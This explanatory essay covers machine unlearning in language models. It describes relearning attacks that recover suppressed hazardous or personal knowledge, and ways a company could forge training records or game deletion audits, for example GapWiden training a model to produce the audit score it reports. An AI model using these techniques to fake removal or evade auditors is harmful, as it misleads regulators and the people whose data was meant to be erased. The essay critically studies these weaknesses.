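Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU alone adds little, but combined with CIR it beats SAM on two of the three datasets. The test sets are small. The cybersecurity set has 203 questions, with a fifth of them held out, so the three-point difference between MCU and SAM is little more than one question.

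The explanation is better supported than the size of the gain. When the researchers removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, about the same as with CIR alone. The benefit therefore depends on which directions the loss excludes. The pattern of dominant changes and fast recovery also appeared with other unlearning losses and different amounts of forget data.

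The researchers also tested an attack in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to match its activations on part of the forget set. This raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after CIR and MCU only from 25.8% to 28.7%. They describe this attack as strictly stronger than ordinary relearning, but ordinary relearning reached 31.6% on the same questions. They did not test jailbreaks or rounding the weights.

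### Starting again from the outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues asked whether a better training target would make unlearning last. They trained the original model to imitate the outputs of a reference model that had never trained on the unwanted material. This is an ideal target, which real unlearning methods can only approximate. The original model came to behave much like the reference model, but a little fine-tuning quickly brought the unwanted ability back. When they instead trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the same outputs, it learned the ability under fine-tuning about as slowly as the reference model did.

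Both networks had the same target but different starting weights. This is the clearest evidence that unlearning can be reversed because of what a method keeps of the original model, at least for the small models and simple abilities in the experiment.

The second network is an example of distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. For unlearning, the teacher is the unlearned model. If the student starts from random weights and the distillation text contains nothing about the forgotten answer Y, then

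$$I(\theta_{\text{student}};\,Y)\;\le\;I(\text{teacher's outputs on that text};\,Y)$$

The student can't learn information that doesn't affect the teacher outputs it is trained on. In the two-weight model after unlearning, r is 0 and s is 3.87, so the teacher gives "Trieste" and "Gorizia" equal probability. A student trained only on these probabilities can't recover the sign of s.

The limit applies to everything in the outputs, including small differences in probability. If gradient ascent made "Trieste" suspiciously unlikely compared with other cities, a student trained on questions about Maran can learn that hint. Distillation therefore removes hidden knowledge only if the first unlearning step kept it out of the outputs.

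Training a fresh student requires a great deal of computation. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a partly randomised copy of the teacher. Apart from the scaling of the noise, the starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\,\xi$$

where ξ is random noise. A larger α erases more and requires more repair. Suppose ξ has a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.6, the stored value s falls from 3.87 to about 1.55 plus noise, and its sign still gives the right birthplace 99.5% of the time. With α = 0.9, the sign is right only 67% of the time.

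On artificial tasks, such as forgetting Korean while keeping English, the strongest version of UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues also found that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP. The saving over retraining is modest, and distillation makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one.

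### Models that never learned the material

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can filter it out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But filtering can't help with a model that already exists, or with a deletion request that arrives after training.

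O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models treated with the post-training methods in the comparison withstood. The text teaches the missing material, so a filtered model should eventually learn it. The result indicates how much training a model needs to do so when it has little stored knowledge to build on.

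The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and unlearning has the same limit.

### What a fixed budget can guarantee

The table lists the heaviest relearning test described above for each approach.

| Approach | Cost | Attack budget | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | An extra gradient calculation per step | 100 passes over four fifths of a WMDP forget set | Its developers, and the papers on JensUn and MCU |
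| Layered unlearning | One unlearning stage per fold | Fine-tuning on up to two of three folds | Qian and colleagues |
| Distance from the original | Lower accuracy in the most resistant models | Fine-tuning image classifiers on the retain set | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| JensUn | About 15 minutes on two GPUs for a 3-billion-parameter model | 1,000 steps on part of the forget set | Its developers |
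| BLADE | Roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as most rivals, with less memory | One pass over the forget set | Its developers |
| MCU with CIR | Analysis of the activations before unlearning | 100 passes over four fifths of a WMDP forget set | Its developers |
| Distillation (UNDO) | 60% to 80% of retraining at full strength | Fine-tuning on the forgotten ability | Its developers |
| Data filtering | Pretraining from scratch, plus less than 1% | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Its developers |

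This table can't be used to rank the approaches, because the models, facts and attacks differ. Even two attacks of a thousand steps are very different if one trains on 40 questions and the other on new documents. The people who proposed each method also ran most of the tests, and they have less reason than a rival to keep looking for a stronger attack.

A successful defence has the form

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\;s\big(a(\theta_{\text{unlearned}})\big)\;\le\;t$$

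where 𝒜 is the set of attacks that the tester tried, a(θ) is the model after an attack, s is its score on the forgotten facts, and t is the highest acceptable score. This supports a claim about those attacks on those facts. It doesn't cover a higher learning rate, different text or a longer run, and it can't show that the information is gone. JensUn's rise from 3 to 9 correct answers might have levelled off after 1,000 steps, or it might have continued.

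Small tests leave uncertainty even within the budget. JensUn's result of 0 correct answers out of 18 would occur about 15% of the time even if the true recovery rate were 10%.

A training budget is more informative when the tester also measures how much training a model never trained on the facts needs to reach the same score. Suppose an unlearned model regains the facts after 1,000 steps and the other model needs 50,000 to learn them. The method has slowed recovery, but the attacker still saves 49,000 steps by starting from the unlearned weights. If both models need 50,000 steps, the unlearned weights offer no advantage in this attack.

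The value of delaying recovery depends on why the information was removed. For hazardous knowledge, a developer may be satisfied if recovering it from the model takes as much work as learning it from other sources. But if the weights are published, the attacker decides how much effort to spend, and can try again years later with cheaper computers and better attacks. Someone who asks for their personal data to be erased has not agreed to let it remain recoverable, even with great effort.

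## Whether an outsider can verify a deletion

Suppose Ilse Maran asks a company to delete her biography from its language model, and the company says it has. Most of the tests described so far require the model's weights or a retrained model, and she has neither. She can question the chatbot, and she may be able to get a regulator to inspect the company's records.

She may want to know whether the company used the biography to make the model it now runs, and whether that model still contains information from it. The answers can differ. If the company retrains without the biography, the new model may still contain her birthplace from an interview. If the company instead applies an unlearning method that works perfectly, it runs a model that it once trained on the biography but that no longer contains anything from it.

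*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) points out that deleting the file containing a record prevents future use of that record but doesn't establish whether an existing model still reflects it. A chatbot may also keep notes about its users outside the weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats clearing these notes as a separate outcome, since they may never have been training data.

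### How to forge a training record

Even if the company recorded every training step and the biography occurred in none of them, the record wouldn't be enough to show an auditor that the company hadn't used the biography. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains why.

Their training record lists the weights θ_i before each step and the batch B_i of examples used in that step. An auditor repeats each step from the recorded weights and measures how far the result lies from the next recorded weights. The record is valid if

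$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\,g(\theta_i,B_i)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every step } i$$

where g is the training step, d is a distance between sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. The auditor needs some tolerance because computers round their results, and different machines round them differently.

Researchers first proposed such records to show that someone had trained a model and not stolen it. A thief has only the finished weights and would have to invent a whole plausible history. A company that wants to fake a deletion already has the true history and needs to change only a few entries:

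1. Each training step moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch.
2. Different batches can have nearly the same average gradient.
3. For every step that used the biography, the company looks for a batch without it that produces nearly the same step.
4. The company writes the new batches into the record and leaves all the weights as they were.

The altered record is valid and doesn't contain the biography, but the model hasn't changed at all. This is forging.

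Suppose a model has one weight and a batch of four examples has gradients 5, 1, 0 and 2, where the 5 comes from the biography. The average is 2. A batch without the biography, with gradients 3, 2, 1 and 2, has the same average, so it moves the weight equally far. A real forgery is only approximate because it has to match all the weights at once.

Larger batches make this easier because individual examples matter less. Let σ² be the variance of the step that a single random example would cause, added up over all the weights. For a batch of b random examples, the probability that its step differs from the average step by ε or more is at most

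$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Two batches within ε of the average are within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forgeable datasets exist for any tolerance above zero, if the company can choose its batch size and collect as much data as it likes. But the bound has to hold at every step, so a long record might require far larger batches than anyone would use.

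They also tried forging steps on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a step that had used a particular image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the batch whose update came closest to the recorded weights. The remaining error was below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. They forged only a sample of single steps, not a complete record.

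Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness to a retrained model can't define unlearning, because training with or without the data could produce the same weights. They also conclude that a list of weights and batches can't by itself prove that a company retrained. The only claim anyone could audit is that the company ran a particular procedure under outside scrutiny.

The first conclusion is convincing against definitions that consider only the final weights. The retraining standard, however, compares how often two procedures produce each kind of model, and batches sampled honestly at random would almost never reproduce a forged history. Thudi and colleagues answer that a company could adjust how it samples batches until the frequencies match. The standard therefore has to specify the sampling too, and an auditor has to check it.

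None of this shows that the information has gone. If Maran's birthplace occurs only in the biography and nobody could guess it, the substitute batches don't contain it, yet they seem to lead to a model that answers "Trieste". The information must enter either through the company's choice of batches, which it compared with the true step, or through the small errors that the auditor tolerates. An auditor can therefore try to tolerate only smaller errors or prevent the company from choosing the batches. Someone who gets the model to answer "Trieste" has also found good evidence that the record is false.

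### Can an auditor detect a forgery?

A smaller tolerance works only if honest errors are smaller than forged ones. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the two on four small networks in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. At ordinary 32-bit precision, honest recomputation differed from the record by at most about 10⁻⁶. Forgeries that replaced every example in a batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, while those that replaced only one example produced errors from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error.

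A forger has to succeed at every step that used the deleted example. This is hardest when the model's loss on that example is high, as it often is early in training, because few other examples then have a similar effect. Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries can't fool an informed auditor.

Two of their results make this less reassuring for language models. First, in bfloat16, a less precise number format that is common in large training runs, a forger who replaced one example in a batch of 100 produced errors about the same size as honest ones, or ten times as large. Second, honest errors depend on the hardware. An auditor who sees differences of 10⁻⁸ on one graphics card might set that as the tolerance, then reject an honest record from a different card because it differs by 10⁻⁶. The largest network they tested had 5.7 million weights, and the only transformer, the type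 of network used for language models, had about 660,000.

Baluta and colleagues had earlier proposed allowing no error. A computation can be repeated exactly with the original hardware, software and random seeds, and they proved that the existing forging methods can't achieve an exact match. Suliman and colleagues accept this standard for high-stakes cases but consider it unrealistic as a general rule, since the auditor often won't have the original machines.

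Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much forging data exists in the first place. For a deleted example x\*, they consider all possible data points x that satisfy

$$\lVert\nabla f(\theta,x)-\nabla f(\theta,x^*)\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where f is the loss. Under certain smoothness conditions, they prove that the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

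Here d is the number of dimensions of a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which a data point can change with little effect on the gradient. If d is 10 and r is 2, the exponent is 4, so reducing the tolerance tenfold makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They extend the result to batches and argue that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which a statistical test could detect.

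This is consistent with the earlier theorem, because Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the batches grow, while Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. But the bound measures volume in a continuous space, and it implies a small probability only if the data are spread out smoothly. Text consists of separate tokens, and the web contains many copied passages. A second copy of Maran's biography would be a perfect substitute for the first and wouldn't look unusual. The bound also describes random draws, whereas a forger searches for a match. The bound is a good reason to doubt that forging is always easy, but nobody has used it to audit a language model.

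### Proofs that keep the data secret

The other defence controls the procedure with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company convince an auditor that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The company first publishes a commitment to both, a short code that hides them but prevents the company from substituting different data or weights later.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, apply this to retraining. Each record i in the committed dataset gets a secret bit b_i, which is 1 if the company may use the record and 0 if it must leave it out. The gradient for a training step is then, in simplified form,

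$$\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i}\sum_i b_i\,\nabla\ell_i$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on record i. If Maran's biography has the bit 0, its gradient is multiplied by zero. The company proves that it computed each step this way. For a later deletion request, it must combine the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1.

A company could do the computation correctly but still hand-pick the batches, so Wang and colleagues choose them with a verifiable random function, whose output the company can't control and anyone can check. With 1,024 records, one of them deleted, a company that picks its own batches of ten has about 3 × 10²³ to choose from, while one with imposed batches gets 103 in each pass through the data. This makes a chance match far less likely, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether the remaining probability is negligible.

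Random batches don't help against copies, because the second copy of the biography will still turn up in one of them. The company must therefore also prove, for every record in a batch, whether its gradient is suspiciously close to that of the deleted record. It is less clear what should happen to such a record. It may belong to someone else who has a right to keep it in the data, and a malicious user could use deletion requests to get other people's records removed.

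This is the most direct answer to the forging argument, but it concerns only whether the company used the data. It assumes that the commitment covers everything that went into the model, including any earlier pretraining. The demonstration was also very small. Wang and colleagues timed a single training step with at most 50 examples, on a regression with four input features and a neural network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The network's proof took 0.94 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

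#### Proofs for language models

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days.

Proofs of fine-tuning are more practical, because the company can train a small set of added weights and leave the rest alone. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that a released model came from a public starting model through a declared training program and a committed dataset. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that the model's computation, the gradients and the weight update were done correctly at each step, and applies this to Llama 2.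 If the biography entered the model through fine-tuning, a company could fine-tune again without it and prove that it had done so. If the public starting model had already seen the biography, the proof would be correct but wouldn't help Maran.

A company could also prove that it ran an approximate unlearning method. *ZK-APEX* (2025) addresses this case. Such a proof would expose a company that did nothing, but even a perfect proof that a company ran gradient ascent wouldn't show that the information is gone from the model, because relearning experiments have repeatedly recovered what gradient ascent suppressed.

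Liang and colleagues leave the training out of the proof altogether. The company commits to its weights θ, the auditor then chooses some texts S, and the company proves the value of

$$v=L(f_\theta(S))$$

where f_θ is the model and L is a measure such as the loss. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the company can't adjust the model to them. The researchers measured the main operations of models with up to 13 billion weights, for which the proof took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this to compare the loss on "Ilse Maran was born in Trieste" with the loss on the same sentence with "Gorizia". A clear preference for Trieste would be evidence that the information remains. No preference would be weak evidence that it has gone, since the auditor can't fine-tune the model or look inside it.

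| System | What a company can prove | Which question it bears on | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkUnlearner* | It retrained on committed data without the deleted records | Use of the data | One step of two tiny models |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | It fine-tuned a public model on committed data | Use of the data, in fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning with small added matrices |
| *VeriLoRA* | It carried out each fine-tuning step correctly | Use of the data, in fine-tuning only | Llama 2 |
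| *zkLLMPoT* | Its committed model has a certain loss on the auditor's texts | Remaining information, as far as the output reveals it | Main operations of models up to 13 billion weights |

### Membership inference

Maran could try to find out for herself with a membership inference attack, like the one in MUSE's privacy test. If the service shows token probabilities, she could compute the loss on her biography and conclude that the model trained on it if

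$$L(\theta;\text{biography})<t$$

The threshold t is hard to choose. A text can have a low loss because the model trained on it, or because it is full of stock phrases and well-known facts. To tell these apart, she would need to know how low the loss would be in a model that never saw the biography, which again requires a retrained model. Other people's biographies are an imperfect substitute, because they differ in subject, style and date. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, summarise earlier studies as finding that these attacks give weak and confounded signals on language models and lack a valid null hypothesis, which means that nobody can say how often the test would raise a false alarm.

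The test is even weaker as evidence of a deletion, because then the absence of a signal has to count. Suppose that an attack flags 10% of the texts a model trained on and 1% of the texts it didn't. Maran thinks it equally likely that the company did or didn't retrain without her biography, and the attack doesn't flag it. The probability that the company retrained rises only to

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.90}\approx 52\%$$

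An unlearning method can raise the loss on a woman's biography to an ordinary level while leaving her birthplace in the weights. The loss may also stay low after a genuine deletion if a newspaper quoted the biography at length.

Maran could get a better test by picking one of 1,000 random strings and inserting it in the biography before publishing it. If the company didn't use her text, the model would have only a one in 1,000 chance of giving that string the lowest loss, so that result would be good evidence that the company did use it. After a deletion, an ordinary rank for the string would again show only that this one signal has disappeared. Tiwary and colleagues mention a similar method, in which data owners plant watermarks and look for them after unlearning. Wang and colleagues doubt such comparisons of predictions in general, because training on different data can produce models with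 indistinguishable predictions.

### Evidence from the company itself

In November 2026, Tiwary and colleagues proposed that the company should supply evidence, since it has both the original and the unlearned model. For each token y_t of an answer to a question x, it computes how much less likely the token has become:

$$g_t=\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

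The gap, G, is the average of g_t over the answer. If a token of Maran's answer typically had a probability of 0.9 before the deletion and 0.001 after, G is log 900, or 6.8. The company also computes G for the retain set, where it should be close to zero. The researchers define auditability as how well G separates the two sets, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none.

They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and MUSE. On TOFU's 10% task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, NPO had an auditability of 1.000 and gradient ascent only 0.623. For methods with a low score they add a training stage called GapWiden, which minimises

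$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\max(0,\,m-G)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[h(g_t)\big]$$

The first term increases the gap on the forget set F until it reaches m = 6. The second penalises any gap on the retain set R through a function h that grows with the size of g_t. γ and α are weights. With the full method, gradient ascent's auditability rose to 1.000.

The gap shows that the company changed the model's output on the requested data. If someone checks the calculation, it would expose a company that forged its record and left the model untouched. But it isn't evidence of removal, because any kind of suppression also makes "Trieste" less likely. NPO passes the audit perfectly, though models unlearned with NPO have leaked much of what they were supposed to forget under adversarial questions and after rounding. The score is even less informative after GapWiden, because the company has trained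 the model to produce exactly the number that it then reports.

An honest company could also fail. If other documents contain the same facts, as in the DUSK experiment, there would be little or no gap on questions about those facts even if the company had really retrained.

Maran would also have to trust the company's calculations. This problem looks solvable, because the protocol by Liang and colleagues can in principle compare two committed models on texts that an auditor chooses. But it would certify only the change in likelihood, which does not prove deletion.

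#### A sampler that uses the original model

A large gap on the requested data can itself reveal to users that someone asked for a deletion. Tiwary and colleagues therefore add a second stage, GapVeil, which changes how the service writes its answers:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The program computes G for the draft, using both models.
3. If G is below a threshold, the user receives the draft.
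4. Otherwise the program rejects it, blocks the content words it used, and has the original model write another.

If asked about Maran, the original model would draft "Trieste". The unlearned model gives this answer a very low probability, so G is large and the program rejects the draft. For most other questions, the two models give the first draft similar probabilities, so the program accepts it.

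GapVeil hides the deletion well by the researchers' measure, which is an attacker's advantage over guessing, where 0.5 would be perfect detection. That advantage was between 0.10 and 0.37 for the unlearning methods alone and between 0.11 and 0.15 with GapVeil. Average performance on the retain set also improved on TOFU, but it fell from 0.57 to 0.38 on MUSE's news articles. The researchers attribute that drop to the large overlap between the forget and retain sets.

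But the company now runs the original model for every answer and uses the unlearned model only as a detector, so the service still contains everything it learned from the biography. Maran gets an output filter whose trigger draws on unusually detailed information. That may be enough if she only wants the chatbot to stop discussing her, but it is odd to present the filter as evidence of deletion, since a company that had deleted the original model couldn't run the system. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that anyone who obtained either set of weights might use the gap between the models to extract the deleted data, so their method requires the weights to stay secret.

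*Deletion You Can Check* takes a more demanding approach for models whose fine-tuning data are known. The evaluator repeats the fine-tuning without the forget set and uses the resulting model as a reference. Before judging any unlearning method, the evaluator must show that each measure gives the correct result on controls whose history is known. This approach can provide evidence about remaining information because it includes the comparison that Maran lacks. It also makes the unlearning method partly redundant because, as the paper notes, a company that can retrain for a given request can deploy the retrained model instead.

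### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for example when they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. The right has exceptions, such as for freedom of expression and legal claims. The article doesn't mention AI models, and *Deletion You Can Check* notes that it doesn't define how to test them for residual influence. But Article 5(2) requires the company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles, so Maran doesn't bear the burden of evidence alone.

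Goel and colleagues describe regulations like the GDPR as mandating removal from a model's internal representations. The GDPR's text requires the erasure of personal data, so this reading depends on whether the model's weights count as containing any.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists membership inference and the reconstruction of training data among the attacks that a company should test.

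This standard mainly concerns the information that remains in the model. It is stricter than checking a few answers, since someone might plausibly use published weights to relearn what was deleted, but less strict than requiring that no information remain in the weights. In the Board's view, if a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, it may. Authorities can order a company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

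The US Federal Trade Commission has focused on where a model came from. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app with face recognition, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. It issued similar orders to WW International in 2022, over children's data in a weight-loss app, and to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. Because these orders require destroying the whole model, nobody has to establish what the weights contain or whether unlearning works. The regulator still has to know whether the company kept a copy, and for this the Everalbum order relied on a written statement under penalty of perjury.

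In November 2025, two courts reached different results on whether a model's weights contained copies of copyrighted works. The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics a model has memorised and can reproduce are copies within the model. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights didn't store them. The cases concerned different laws, models and evidence. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that stops a model from printing the lyrics might leave the unlawful copy in place.

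### What companies promise

Companies' statements about deletion are often less specific than any of these standards. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that AI developers tell musicians their music can be removed from a model later, though it doesn't name a company that has said so. Houghton quotes Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy, who warns creators not to confuse a contractual promise to remove works from future training with proof that an existing model has forgotten them. A company can keep such a promise without changing the model it already has.

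In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block information about the person only by blocking all of it. The answer was at least clear, because OpenAI offered suppression and didn't call it deletion.
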